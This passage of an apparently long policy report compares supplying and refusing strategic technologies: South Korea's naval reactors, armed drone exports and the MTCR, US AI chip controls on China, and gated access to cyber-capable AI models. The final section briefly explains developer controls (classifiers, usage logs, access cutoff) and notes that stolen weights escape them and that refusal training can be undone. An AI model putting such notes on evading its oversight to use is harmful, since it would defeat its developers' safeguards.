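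Under its plan, South Korea, unlike Australia, would provide its own reactor and make the fuel at home from imported uranium enriched to 20 per cent or less. This fuel is safer than weapons-grade fuel because nobody could use it in a practical bomb without enriching it further. But South Korea would learn to design naval reactors and make their fuel, while Australia would learn only to operate them. South Korea would also gain a military reason to want an enrichment plant. Its civil power stations have never really given it a reason to want one, because they have plenty of foreign suppliers.

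North Korea displayed the hull of an 8,700-ton submarine in December 2025 and may have a nuclear-powered vessel before South Korea does. A naval arms race between the two would not add a nuclear-armed state. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) reports that China's ambassador objected at an IAEA meeting on 18 November 2026, saying that all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel for South Korea's submarines. The United States answered that the agency could negotiate this with South Korea.

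South Korea still has no supplier for the uranium. Its talks with the United States on submarines, enrichment and reprocessing opened in June 2026, but a second round planned for July had not taken place by November. Four Democratic senators warned Trump in January that the project could undermine American non-proliferation policy, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea's nuclear submarine plan faces new hurdles*, and their party will control Congress when the programme is due to begin.

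## Armed drones: refusal to sell and the arrival of other suppliers

Few countries can sell an enrichment plant, and the main ones have restrained their exports since the 1970s, so a state that one supplier refuses often finds no other. Armed drones (remotely piloted aircraft that carry missiles or bombs) were similarly hard to buy until about 2011, when China began selling them widely. Turkey followed, while the United States continued to refuse most buyers. Unlike a country that hosts another state's nuclear bombs, a country that buys armed drones decides when to use them, so every sale to a new customer adds a state that possesses and controls them. Supplying drones can reduce only the number of states that build their own.

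### Missile rules applied to aircraft

The United States and six other countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now also covers delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. Its 35 members include Turkey but not China. They agree on guidelines and apply them through their own export laws; the MTCR is not a treaty.

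The regime's strictest guidelines cover Category I, which includes unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Members should have "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever their purpose, and approve them only rarely. They may not export factories for making Category I systems at all. Smaller drones that can fly 300 kilometres fall into Category II, where members have more discretion.

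Drones came under these rules because in 1987 most of them flew one-way missions to test the accuracy of missiles, or very short surveillance flights, as the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann explain in a 2020 essay, republished by Majalla as *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft, so leaving drones out would also have opened a loophole. But the American MQ-9 Reaper, in service since 2007, can circle for about a day, fire its missiles and land again. It is more like a slow light bomber than a missile, yet its payload and range put it in Category I. The regime exempts manned aircraft, so it never restricted the sale of F-16 fighters to allies, though they carry far more.

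### Sales by China and Turkey

Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. By the end of 2019 another 18 countries had obtained them. Eleven of these bought from China and only one, France, from the United States. China promised in 1992 to follow the MTCR guidelines, and it says its export models fall just below Category I. The Wing Loong II, for example, has an advertised payload of 480 kilograms. Between 2008 and 2018 China delivered 163 drones able to carry weapons, according to CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*. Its biggest drone customers were the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan.

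In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) studied which countries sought and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. A country's form of government made no significant difference up to 2010, but after that non-democracies were significantly more likely to get them. The three scholars attribute this change to China's entry into the market. Nine of China's eleven buyers were not democracies. The scholars also found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones, so security guarantees could not have removed all the demand.

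Turkey's main armed drone export is Baykar's Bayraktar TB2. The International Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024) puts its price at around $5 million, compared with an estimated $20 million for a Reaper. The TB2's use in Libya, in Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia and in Ukraine attracted many customers. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, records how quickly Turkey overtook China as a supplier.

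| Period | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2019 | 18 new owners of armed drones: 11 bought from China, 1 from the United States | Majalla |
| 2014 | Chinese drone sales peak | CNAS |
| 2018 to September 2023 | 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries: about 45 by Turkey, 18 by China and 6 by the United States | CNAS |
| 2021 | Turkey has become the largest supplier of military drones | CNAS |
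| 2022 | Six countries acquire military drones for the first time, all of them TB2s | CNAS |
| December 2023 | At least 26 states have Turkish drones, and seven more await delivery | International Crisis Group |

Some of these figures count countries and others count sales, so they cannot be combined into one series. The count of 69 sales also excludes Israel and Iran. But all the sources show that the United States sold very few armed drones while the number of owners grew several times over.

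### Whether refusal made Turkey a producer

Turkey bought unarmed American surveillance drones, the GNAT 750, in the mid-1990s for its war against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). In 2009 it asked for Reapers, according to Grey Dynamics' *Bayraktar TB-2*. The main obstacle was Congress, not the Obama administration. In May 2012 Turkey's president, Abdullah Gül, said that the administration favoured a drone sale and was trying to persuade Congress (AFP's *Turkey pushes US for sale of drones* (2012)). Congress did not agree. About two years later, according to a newspaper report relayed by Trend, a Turkish official admitted that the request for armed Reapers had not been "perfectly realistic" and said that unarmed ones might do.

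The dates do not fit well with Grey Dynamics' account of the TB2 as the result of this failure. Baykar began developing drones in 2000. In 2004 the Turkish procurement agency offered private companies large contracts for the first time, and the Anka, a bigger drone from a different manufacturer, also dates from the early 2000s. According to TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Turkey’s Path to Drone Power*, state-funded work on the TB2 started in 2009, the year of the Reaper request and three years before that request stalled. Turkey pursued its own drones despite receiving American and Israeli surveillance drones.

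Turkey would therefore almost certainly have built drones anyway. Refusal probably affected how soon it armed them and how much it spent. RealClearWorld's *Turkey and the Narrative Around Drones* (2021) dates the first Turkish efforts to just after the GNAT purchase, but says they became a high priority when Turkey failed to obtain armed American systems. The Anka began as an unarmed surveillance aircraft, and the TB2 did not carry laser-guided weapons until 2015. If the Turkish forces had had a fleet of Reapers, they might have ordered fewer TB2s, leaving Baykar with less money and less combat experience to offer foreign customers.

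The refusal may have mattered most through its effect on exports. In the inequality at the start of this history, a refused state that builds its own weapon counts as one new holder, but Turkey went on to supply armed drones to more than two dozen others. Turkey is a member of the MTCR, but the regime restrained it less than it restrained the United States. The TB2 is small enough to fall outside Category I. The larger Akıncı falls within it because it can carry more than a tonne, yet Turkey has sold it to Saudi Arabia and other countries.

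### Whether refusal caused the wider spread

CNAS blames American adherence to the MTCR for Chinese and Turkish competition. If that is right, China's customers should mostly be countries that Washington had turned away, and some were. Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates all tried to buy American drones before they bought Chinese ones, and the Emirates got permission only for an unarmed version of the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor. Pakistan had also asked unsuccessfully for armed Predators. But Good Authority lists Uzbekistan and Myanmar among the countries with armed drones, and neither was a likely American customer under any policy.

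Even where a refusal came first, it did not directly increase the number of countries with armed drones, because Jordan and Saudi Arabia would also have had them if the United States had sold them Reapers. American refusal could have raised the total only indirectly, by giving Chinese and Turkish manufacturers orders that helped them expand and sell to others. That probably happened to some extent, but China was developing drones for its own forces anyway. The main cause of the spread was that a second supplier had a usable product and few scruples about who bought it. American and Israeli restraint had kept the number of owners at three for about ten years after the United States first fired missiles from a drone in 2001.

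The neighbour effect appears in North Africa. After Morocco acquired TB2s in 2021, Algeria ordered more Turkish and Chinese drones. Algeria already had drones, so its arsenal grew but the number of countries with drones did not.

American sales do not appear to have ended any country's national drone programme. France and Italy bought American drones and still joined Germany in developing a European one, to reduce their reliance on American technology (The Cipher Brief). That aircraft is not due in service until around 2030, and having Reapers in the meantime may have made the project less urgent. Britain comes closest to a case in which American drones replaced a national programme. The British company BAE Systems flew a large prototype called Mantis in 2009, but the government later ordered a new version of the Reaper instead. The collapse of a joint project with France contributed to that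 choice.

### The American rule changes

From 2017 the United States asked the other MTCR members to relax the rules for slower drones, but the regime works by consensus and they did not agree. In July 2020 the Trump administration began on its own to treat Category I drones that cannot fly faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) gives the official case for the change, presenting it as a way of implementing the presumption of denial. The change also followed years of lobbying by American manufacturers, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The Biden administration kept the policy.

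In September 2025 the State Department went further and said that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. An official told Reuters (2025) that the new policy would make American drones the leaders in a market that the United States had been leaving to Turkish and Chinese sellers. Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that the change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9s. The Commerce Department eased its own drone controls in August 2026, partly because buyers could get some of the controlled items elsewhere (Steptoe).

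The 2020 change led to few sales. The Trump administration soon notified Congress of proposed sales of armed drones to Taiwan and the Emirates, but the Emirati purchase stalled, and in 2022 the Emirates reportedly planned to buy 120 TB2s. India ordered 31 MQ-9Bs, the newest version of the Reaper, in October 2024, and the State Department approved a possible sale of eight to Qatar in March 2025. The MTCR had evidently been only one obstacle, as American drones also cost several times as much as Turkish ones and came with more conditions. Washington also withheld large drones from Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

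Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules on drone exports could help to legitimise looser controls on conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Some experts also fear that a hostile state could turn a large drone into a cruise missile, though two RAND studies played down this risk. The precedent is the more serious worry, because a government that wants to sell missiles can now cite the American decision to reinterpret the rules unilaterally.

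### When another supplier will step in

Arms sellers often argue that if they refuse a buyer, someone else will supply the weapon, and American chip companies now say the same about AI processors. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) treats this as a question of how hard it is for the buyer to change suppliers. Switching is easy if several producers offer a comparable weapon without coordinating their policies, and if the buyer can pay for it without the first seller's aid. It is hard if the new weapon does not work with the buyer's existing equipment, training and repair shops. A sweeping embargo also gives a buyer more reason to switch than a narrow condition does.

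The sellers' argument applies poorly to advanced fighters. Pakistan bought more from China whenever the United States suspended supplies, but it still made concessions to keep its F-16s flying. After the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying Russian air defences, Turkey pressed for more F-16s rather than switching to Russian jets. The argument applies much better to medium-sized drones, because they are fairly cheap, several countries make them, and a buyer can add a few without rebuilding its air force around them. Even so, it was wrong about armed drones in 2005, when almost nobody else was selling them, but largely right ten years later.

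NATO members often coordinated their restrictions on arms for Turkey, which made it harder for Turkey to find an equivalent weapon abroad. This should weaken the claim that someone else will sell, but it also gave Turkey more reason to make its own weapons. The American embargo of 1975–78, imposed after Turkey's invasion of Cyprus, had already led it to invest in its own arms industry. Coordinated refusal works best against states that lack the engineers and money to build their own weapons.

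Stimson also points out a contradiction in the sellers' position. They say arms sales give the United States influence, but a customer that can easily buy elsewhere has little reason to follow American demands. Refusing to sell does, however, give up some control over how drones are used. The 2015 US export policy required buyers to use them in accordance with international law, and the United States can cut off spare parts to buyers that do not. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy its armed Reapers. China imposes far fewer conditions, so once it was willing to sell, an American refusal left the buyer with a similar weapon and fewer limits on using it.

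### Sales that teach the buyer to build

A sale can include the right to assemble the weapon or make parts of it. The MTCR guidelines discourage this for the largest drones by banning the export of factories and requiring buyers to promise not to copy what they receive. Sellers of smaller drones have more freedom. Saudi Arabia jointly produced one Turkish model, the Karayel-SU, and its 2023 order from Baykar also included co-production. Nigeria has discussed a factory for a version of the Anka. Between 2001 and 2023, more than a third of Turkish and Israeli drone sales came with an agreement on joint production or investment, or led to one within three years, compared with about one in forty American sales.

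Some countries buy drones partly to learn how to build them. Serbia and Pakistan said they meant to use purchases from China to start their own programmes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. A country learns only part of what it needs from assembling drones, because the seller can keep supplying the engine, camera and software. The first Anka drone, supposedly wholly Turkish, had a foreign engine, radio and sensors (Middle East Forum's *The Rise and Rise of Turkish Drone Technology*).

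Turkish Aerospace Industries, which makes the Anka drone, began in the 1980s by assembling American F-16s under licence, and learned from the work. American supply therefore helped to create the Turkish drone industry, as did the later American refusal to sell armed drones. Baykar, by contrast, started out making car parts.

A supplier can keep some control over a buyer that builds its own drones. According to RealClearWorld, the United States retains rights over many controlled components, so it can influence whether Turkey may export a nominally Turkish product. After the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, TB2 wreckage contained parts matching those of several American companies, some of which told ProPublica they had taken steps to stop direct sales to Turkey. But cutting off a component gives the buyer a reason to make it. When Canada barred the use of its camera systems on the TB2 that year,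 the Turkish company Aselsan began helping to equip the drone with its own cameras.

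## AI chips: selling to keep buyers dependent

When Canada cut off the cameras for Turkey's TB2 drone, a Turkish company set about replacing them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, argues that a ban on sales to China would likewise speed up Chinese chipmaking, while continued sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Since 2022, the United States has tried both approaches, banning its best chips, allowing weaker ones, banning those, and then allowing stronger ones.

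### What a chip lets its buyer do

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. This takes a vast number of multiplications. An AI chip performs thousands of them at once, and a developer may link tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes many chips if the service is popular.

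Few firms can make such chips, because several stages of production have only one or a few suppliers. Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. For the most advanced chips, TSMC prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, therefore has to print fine circuits in several passes with older machines, which costs more and ruins more chips.

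The buyer of a chip can run any program on it but learns very little about how to make chips. Sales might therefore reduce the number of countries that make advanced chips while raising the number that can train advanced models.

Renting computing power gives the customer less than buying chips does. The chips stay in someone else's data centre, whose owner can see how much capacity the customer uses and can cut off access. But a customer that trains a model on rented chips can keep the weights when the contract ends. Access to a finished model gives the customer even less, because the developer keeps the weights.

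### From the 2022 ban to the H200

The United States first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule aimed to limit China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture those critical for military advantage. The rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections. After BIS banned the H800 too in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20. It had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power but faster memory, which made it poor for training but good for inference.

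In December 2024, BIS also restricted fast memory and more chipmaking equipment to delay China's advanced AI and impair China's semiconductor industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. American governments have kept refusing to sell China the equipment even as they changed their policy on selling it chips. Selling chips without the equipment to make them resembles the sale of Polaris missiles to Britain, which did not include the means to manufacture them.

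| Date | American policy on chips | What followed in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans the A100 and H100 | Firms buy the slower A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Bans those as well | Firms buy the H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, in effect a ban | Nvidia writes off $4.5 billion |
| July–August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 for 15 per cent of the revenue | Beijing discourages purchases, and Nvidia sells only about $50 million worth by late October |
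| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allows the H200, case by case | Very few arrive before August 2026 |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting chips to Chinese firms anywhere | Beijing threatens countermeasures |

The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 but is two generations behind Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions of sale. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and a 25 per cent tariff applied when they passed through the United States.

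American officials defended the sales as a way to keep China dependent. When the H20 returned to the market, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### Dependence or a head start

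On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, again made the case to Congress for selling chips to China. He accepted some limits for national security but said that banning all sales would push China to build up its own industry (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)). He had earlier said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". President Trump made a similar point about chips for China in November, saying that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)).

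The dependence is supposed to come mainly from software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own tools, and moving to a chip from the Chinese company Huawei means rewriting and retesting much of their code. As long as Chinese developers stay with CUDA, Huawei has fewer customers to find faults in its software and pay for its next chip.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, answered in a blog post in January 2026 that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips". He thinks China will build its own industry whatever the United States does, but that this will take many years and sales would only give it a big boost in the meantime. Both he and Huang have commercial interests, since Nvidia would earn money from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Huang is thinking mostly about who will make the world's chips, while Amodei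 is thinking mostly about what China can do with American chips before it has its own.

There is fairly direct evidence that chip sales help Chinese developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a type of chip that American rules allowed until October 2023. The model, released in December 2024, came close to the best American ones on many tests. Part of the result is due to DeepSeek's engineers, who were unusually good at working around the slow connections between the chips, but they still needed the chips to train the model.

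DeepSeek's experience is also evidence that Chinese firms relied on American chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried, with official encouragement, to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training when the attempt failed. The dependence argument holds only if the Chinese government also lets this reliance continue.

### How Beijing responded

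China began discouraging purchases soon after the United States allowed them. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then pressed firms to justify buying it instead of Chinese alternatives.

The H200 is a much better chip, and it met similar resistance. In July 2026, six months after the rule change, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). American reluctance does not explain this well, at least for the later months. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter as saying Kessler had pressed his staff to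 approve sales faster.

The first significant deliveries came in August, when Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import H200s under case-by-case licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Washington had licensed up to about 100,000 chips for each company, but Beijing required them to keep most of these outside the mainland. In November, several large internet companies reportedly had about 10,000 each. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, said that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

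The reported stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company recorded $2.4 billion in sales to China of the chip family that includes the H200 in the quarter to 25 October. At a rough guess of $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips at most, while the reported 600,000 would have cost about $18 billion. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the two anonymous sources for the figure may have been wrong. Either way, far fewer chips entered the mainland than Washington was willing to sell.

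Chinese companies did want the H200. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the H200 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but the prices suggest that a lack of official permission, more than a lack of demand, limited orders.

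The argument for supplying a weapon assumes that the recipient wants its effect rather than the ability to make it. This fits ByteDance and Alibaba well, since they want computing power and care little who makes the chips, but the Chinese government wants a domestic chip industry. Officials reportedly told firms to use the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. In effect, Beijing used American chips to fill a gap while reserving inference, the larger and easier market, for Chinese chipmakers.

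This also limited the boost that Amodei feared. His warning and Huang's promise were both about what would happen if China bought freely, and in 2026 it did not. Even so, a few deliveries of 10,000 H200s can matter to a single developer. Each delivery has about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, and the H200 is a better chip than the ones DeepSeek used.

Nvidia itself then ended the experiment, announcing on 17 November that it was no longer shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Huang had resigned five days earlier over a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. A Georgetown University researcher pointed out in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that Beijing had already refused most deliveries. The halt therefore probably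 did China little harm.

### Whether American policy changed the pace

China was trying to develop its own chips before the export controls began. The government set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and made chips a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. Huawei launched its first large AI training chip, the Ascend 910, in August 2019, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips.

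The drive achieved little, however, while supply was unrestricted. By one industry estimate, factories in China made only about 16 per cent of the chips the country used in 2020, and many of those factories belonged to foreign companies. Chinese AI developers bought Nvidia's products because they were better. This is the best evidence for Huang's position, and it comes from years when nobody in Washington was trying to create dependence.

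American sanctions then led the Chinese government to see its dependence as a vulnerability. In 2018 Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American parts, which nearly ruined the company. In 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei, and in 2020 it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Chinese leaders had therefore seen the United States exploit China's reliance three times before the 2022 controls. Permission to buy the H20 or the H200 was never likely to restore their trust, because Washington could withdraw it as easily as it had granted it.

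The market research firm IDC estimated that Chinese makers supplied about 10 per cent of the AI chips sold in China in the first half of 2023, 20 per cent a year later and 35 per cent in the first half of 2025. Nvidia could legally sell the H20, a weakened chip, for most of the period in which the share rose from 20 to 35 per cent, so those sales did not stop the growth. But the H20 was designed to be poor at training, and these figures cannot show how Nvidia's best chips would have affected Huawei's sales.

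Production figures are less reliable. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, while some private estimates were several times higher. Part of the gap arises because Huawei had obtained about two million processors that TSMC made for an intermediary, so some chips counted as Chinese came from Taiwan. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026, and Huawei announced new chips for each of the next three years. Huawei made these plans before Trump allowed H200 sales to China, and it is not known to have cut them back afterwards.

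Refusing to sell chips and refusing to sell the equipment for making them probably have opposite effects. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but the ban on ASML's best machines and on fast memory limits how many chips Huawei can deliver to them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips. Bessent thinks that China is "probably many years behind".

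As long as Chinese factories sell everything they can make, an imported chip adds to China's computing power without displacing a Chinese one. In the short run this favours Amodei's argument, because sales speed up the development of Chinese models and have little effect on Chinese chipmaking. Huang's argument would be stronger once the factories could meet demand, since American sales would then take customers from Huawei.

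Investors seem to have agreed with both men, expecting less computing power for Chinese models and more business for Chinese chipmakers. On the day after the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, shares in two Chinese AI developers fell by more than 6 per cent and shares in SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). China also has some hold over the United States, which needs its rare earth minerals. Washington had been holding off on new technology restrictions in exchange for a steady supply of them.

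### Friendly buyers

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to regulate sales to the rest of the world with a single rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. The rule limited most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland, to around 50,000 H100-class chips each up to 2027, unless their data centres won special approval. Critics such as Microsoft warned that such limits would send friendly countries to Chinese suppliers.

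The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026. The administration sought to promote sales instead, and in July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI export programme. Under the programme, groups of companies offer foreign governments complete packages of chips, models, software and security, with help from federal lenders. One stated purpose was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI technology from America's adversaries. This extends the reasoning behind the H20 sales to buyers who mostly have no chip industry of their own.

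The Gulf states are the most important of these buyers. On a visit in May 2025, Trump announced a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that American companies would operate. It is eventually meant to draw 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which are far more powerful than the H200, if it met security and reporting requirements.

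The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Huawei's equipment and cut its ties with China to secure a partnership with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This is the clearest case in which the supply of chips, or the prospect of it, changed a buyer's conduct. It resembles the Emirates' decision in 2009 to give up uranium enrichment in return for reactors. Both cases have the same weakness as evidence, because the Emirates had neither an enrichment program nor an advanced chip industry to abandon.

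Friendly countries that the United States refuses to supply are less likely to turn to China for AI chips than they were for armed drones. China had drones to spare in 2015, but in 2025 Kessler expected Huawei to deliver most or all of its output inside China. A Gulf company that wanted 35,000 leading chips had no other supplier, so the United States could attach conditions to the sale. This will change if Chinese production outgrows Chinese demand.

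The United States has also become stricter with friendly countries. The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because American officials think dealers there pass too many on to China. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they send BIS monthly reports, so an American firm can build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. Four days after the rule came out, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Such a ban would be hard to reconcile with the export programme or the Abu Dhabi campus.

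### What the supplier can still control

The United States has little control over a chip after it is delivered. Nvidia stated in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors. The supplier can still withhold repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips, which matters to a developer that wants to keep up with its rivals. But an AI chip can work for years without Nvidia's help, whereas Britain's Trident nuclear system might last only months without American support, according to a British inquiry.

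Washington has more power over data centres in third countries. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Chinese firms took advantage of this. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter controls, forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent.

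BIS (2026) says that the new rule is meant to stop such arrangements from getting round the limits on physical shipments. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H200s.
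2. The supplier has to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre will not provide this information, the supplier must resolve the problem before it ships anything.
3. If the data centre takes on such a Chinese customer later, its owner must apply for permission, even though the chips are already installed.
4. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule was published have 90 days from its effective date to obtain a licence.

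The third step gives the United States a say over equipment abroad that it no longer owns. The United States enforces this mainly by threatening to refuse the operator more chips, which should work well against a company that plans to expand, but less well against one that already has the chips it needs. The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's lawyers point out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, and that Congress had not passed it.

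The rule restricts renting chips almost as strictly as selling them, although a provider can monitor customers and cut off their access. This makes sense if the concern is training, because a Chinese company that lost access would keep any model it had already trained. The rule also makes it harder to maintain the arrangement Beijing preferred, in which Chinese firms used most of their American chips outside the mainland.

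Smuggling is harder to control because nobody can supervise a chip without knowing where it is. Huang had previously denied that chips were being diverted. According to a congressman in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Huang acknowledged in December 2026 that some American AI chips had reached China illegally, but did not say that they were Nvidia's. Some members of Congress want every advanced chip to contain a device that reports its location. Nvidia has developed location software that customers can choose to install, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server.

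Such checks could make sales safer for the United States but less attractive to the buyer. When the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it cited American proposals for tracking as a reason to distrust the H20. The coded locks on American nuclear bombs in Europe involved a similar trade-off, but most of the host countries had no nuclear weapons of their own, whereas China already has a domestic supplier of AI chips in Huawei.

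## AI models released only to selected users

Under gated access, selected users run a model on the developer's terms. This relies on the developer running the model on its own computers, which lets it cut off every user within hours. Nvidia, by contrast, can do little about a chip once it has delivered it. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted gated access in 2026 for models that were unusually good at breaking into computer systems. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, which renewed demands in Europe for home-grown models.

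### How gated access works

The details differ between companies, but the arrangement generally works like this:

1. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers or with a large cloud company. Users send text and files over the internet and receive the model's answers.
2. The developer checks who applicants are and what they want to do. It may also set security requirements, such as logging in with a physical key.
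3. Automatic filters called classifiers read the requests and stop those that look dangerous. Vetted users face fewer of these filters.
4. The developer records how people use the model, so that it can look for misuse spread over many requests.
5. The developer can end a user's access at any time.

Releasing a model only to selected users resembles American custody of nuclear bombs in Europe, except that in peacetime allied pilots could only train to use the bombs, while approved users run the model every day and choose its tasks. The classifiers that screen requests are also less reliable than the coded locks on the bombs, since they let some dangerous requests through and block many harmless ones.

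Unlike a physical weapon, a model can be stolen by copying its weights. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the thief can make more copies for almost nothing. The classifiers and usage records remain on the developer's computers. The copied model keeps its training to refuse some requests, but the thief can undo that with further training.

Users keep whatever the model has produced, even if they never see its weights. A company that loses access still has the list of flaws the model found in its software and any code the model wrote to show how an attacker could exploit them. A skilled user could also train another model on its answers.

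### Claude Mythos Preview and its first users

OpenAI started first, with a small pilot scheme for security professionals. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the pilot began in February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's strongest model for security work.

Anthropic went further on 7 April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company thought the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic gave access to organisations that would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got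 access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which the price was $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Anthropic benefits commercially from a reputation for having the most powerful model, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) calls the launch genuine but partly "theatre". Independent tests are therefore better evidence of whether the restriction was necessary. The main ones came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

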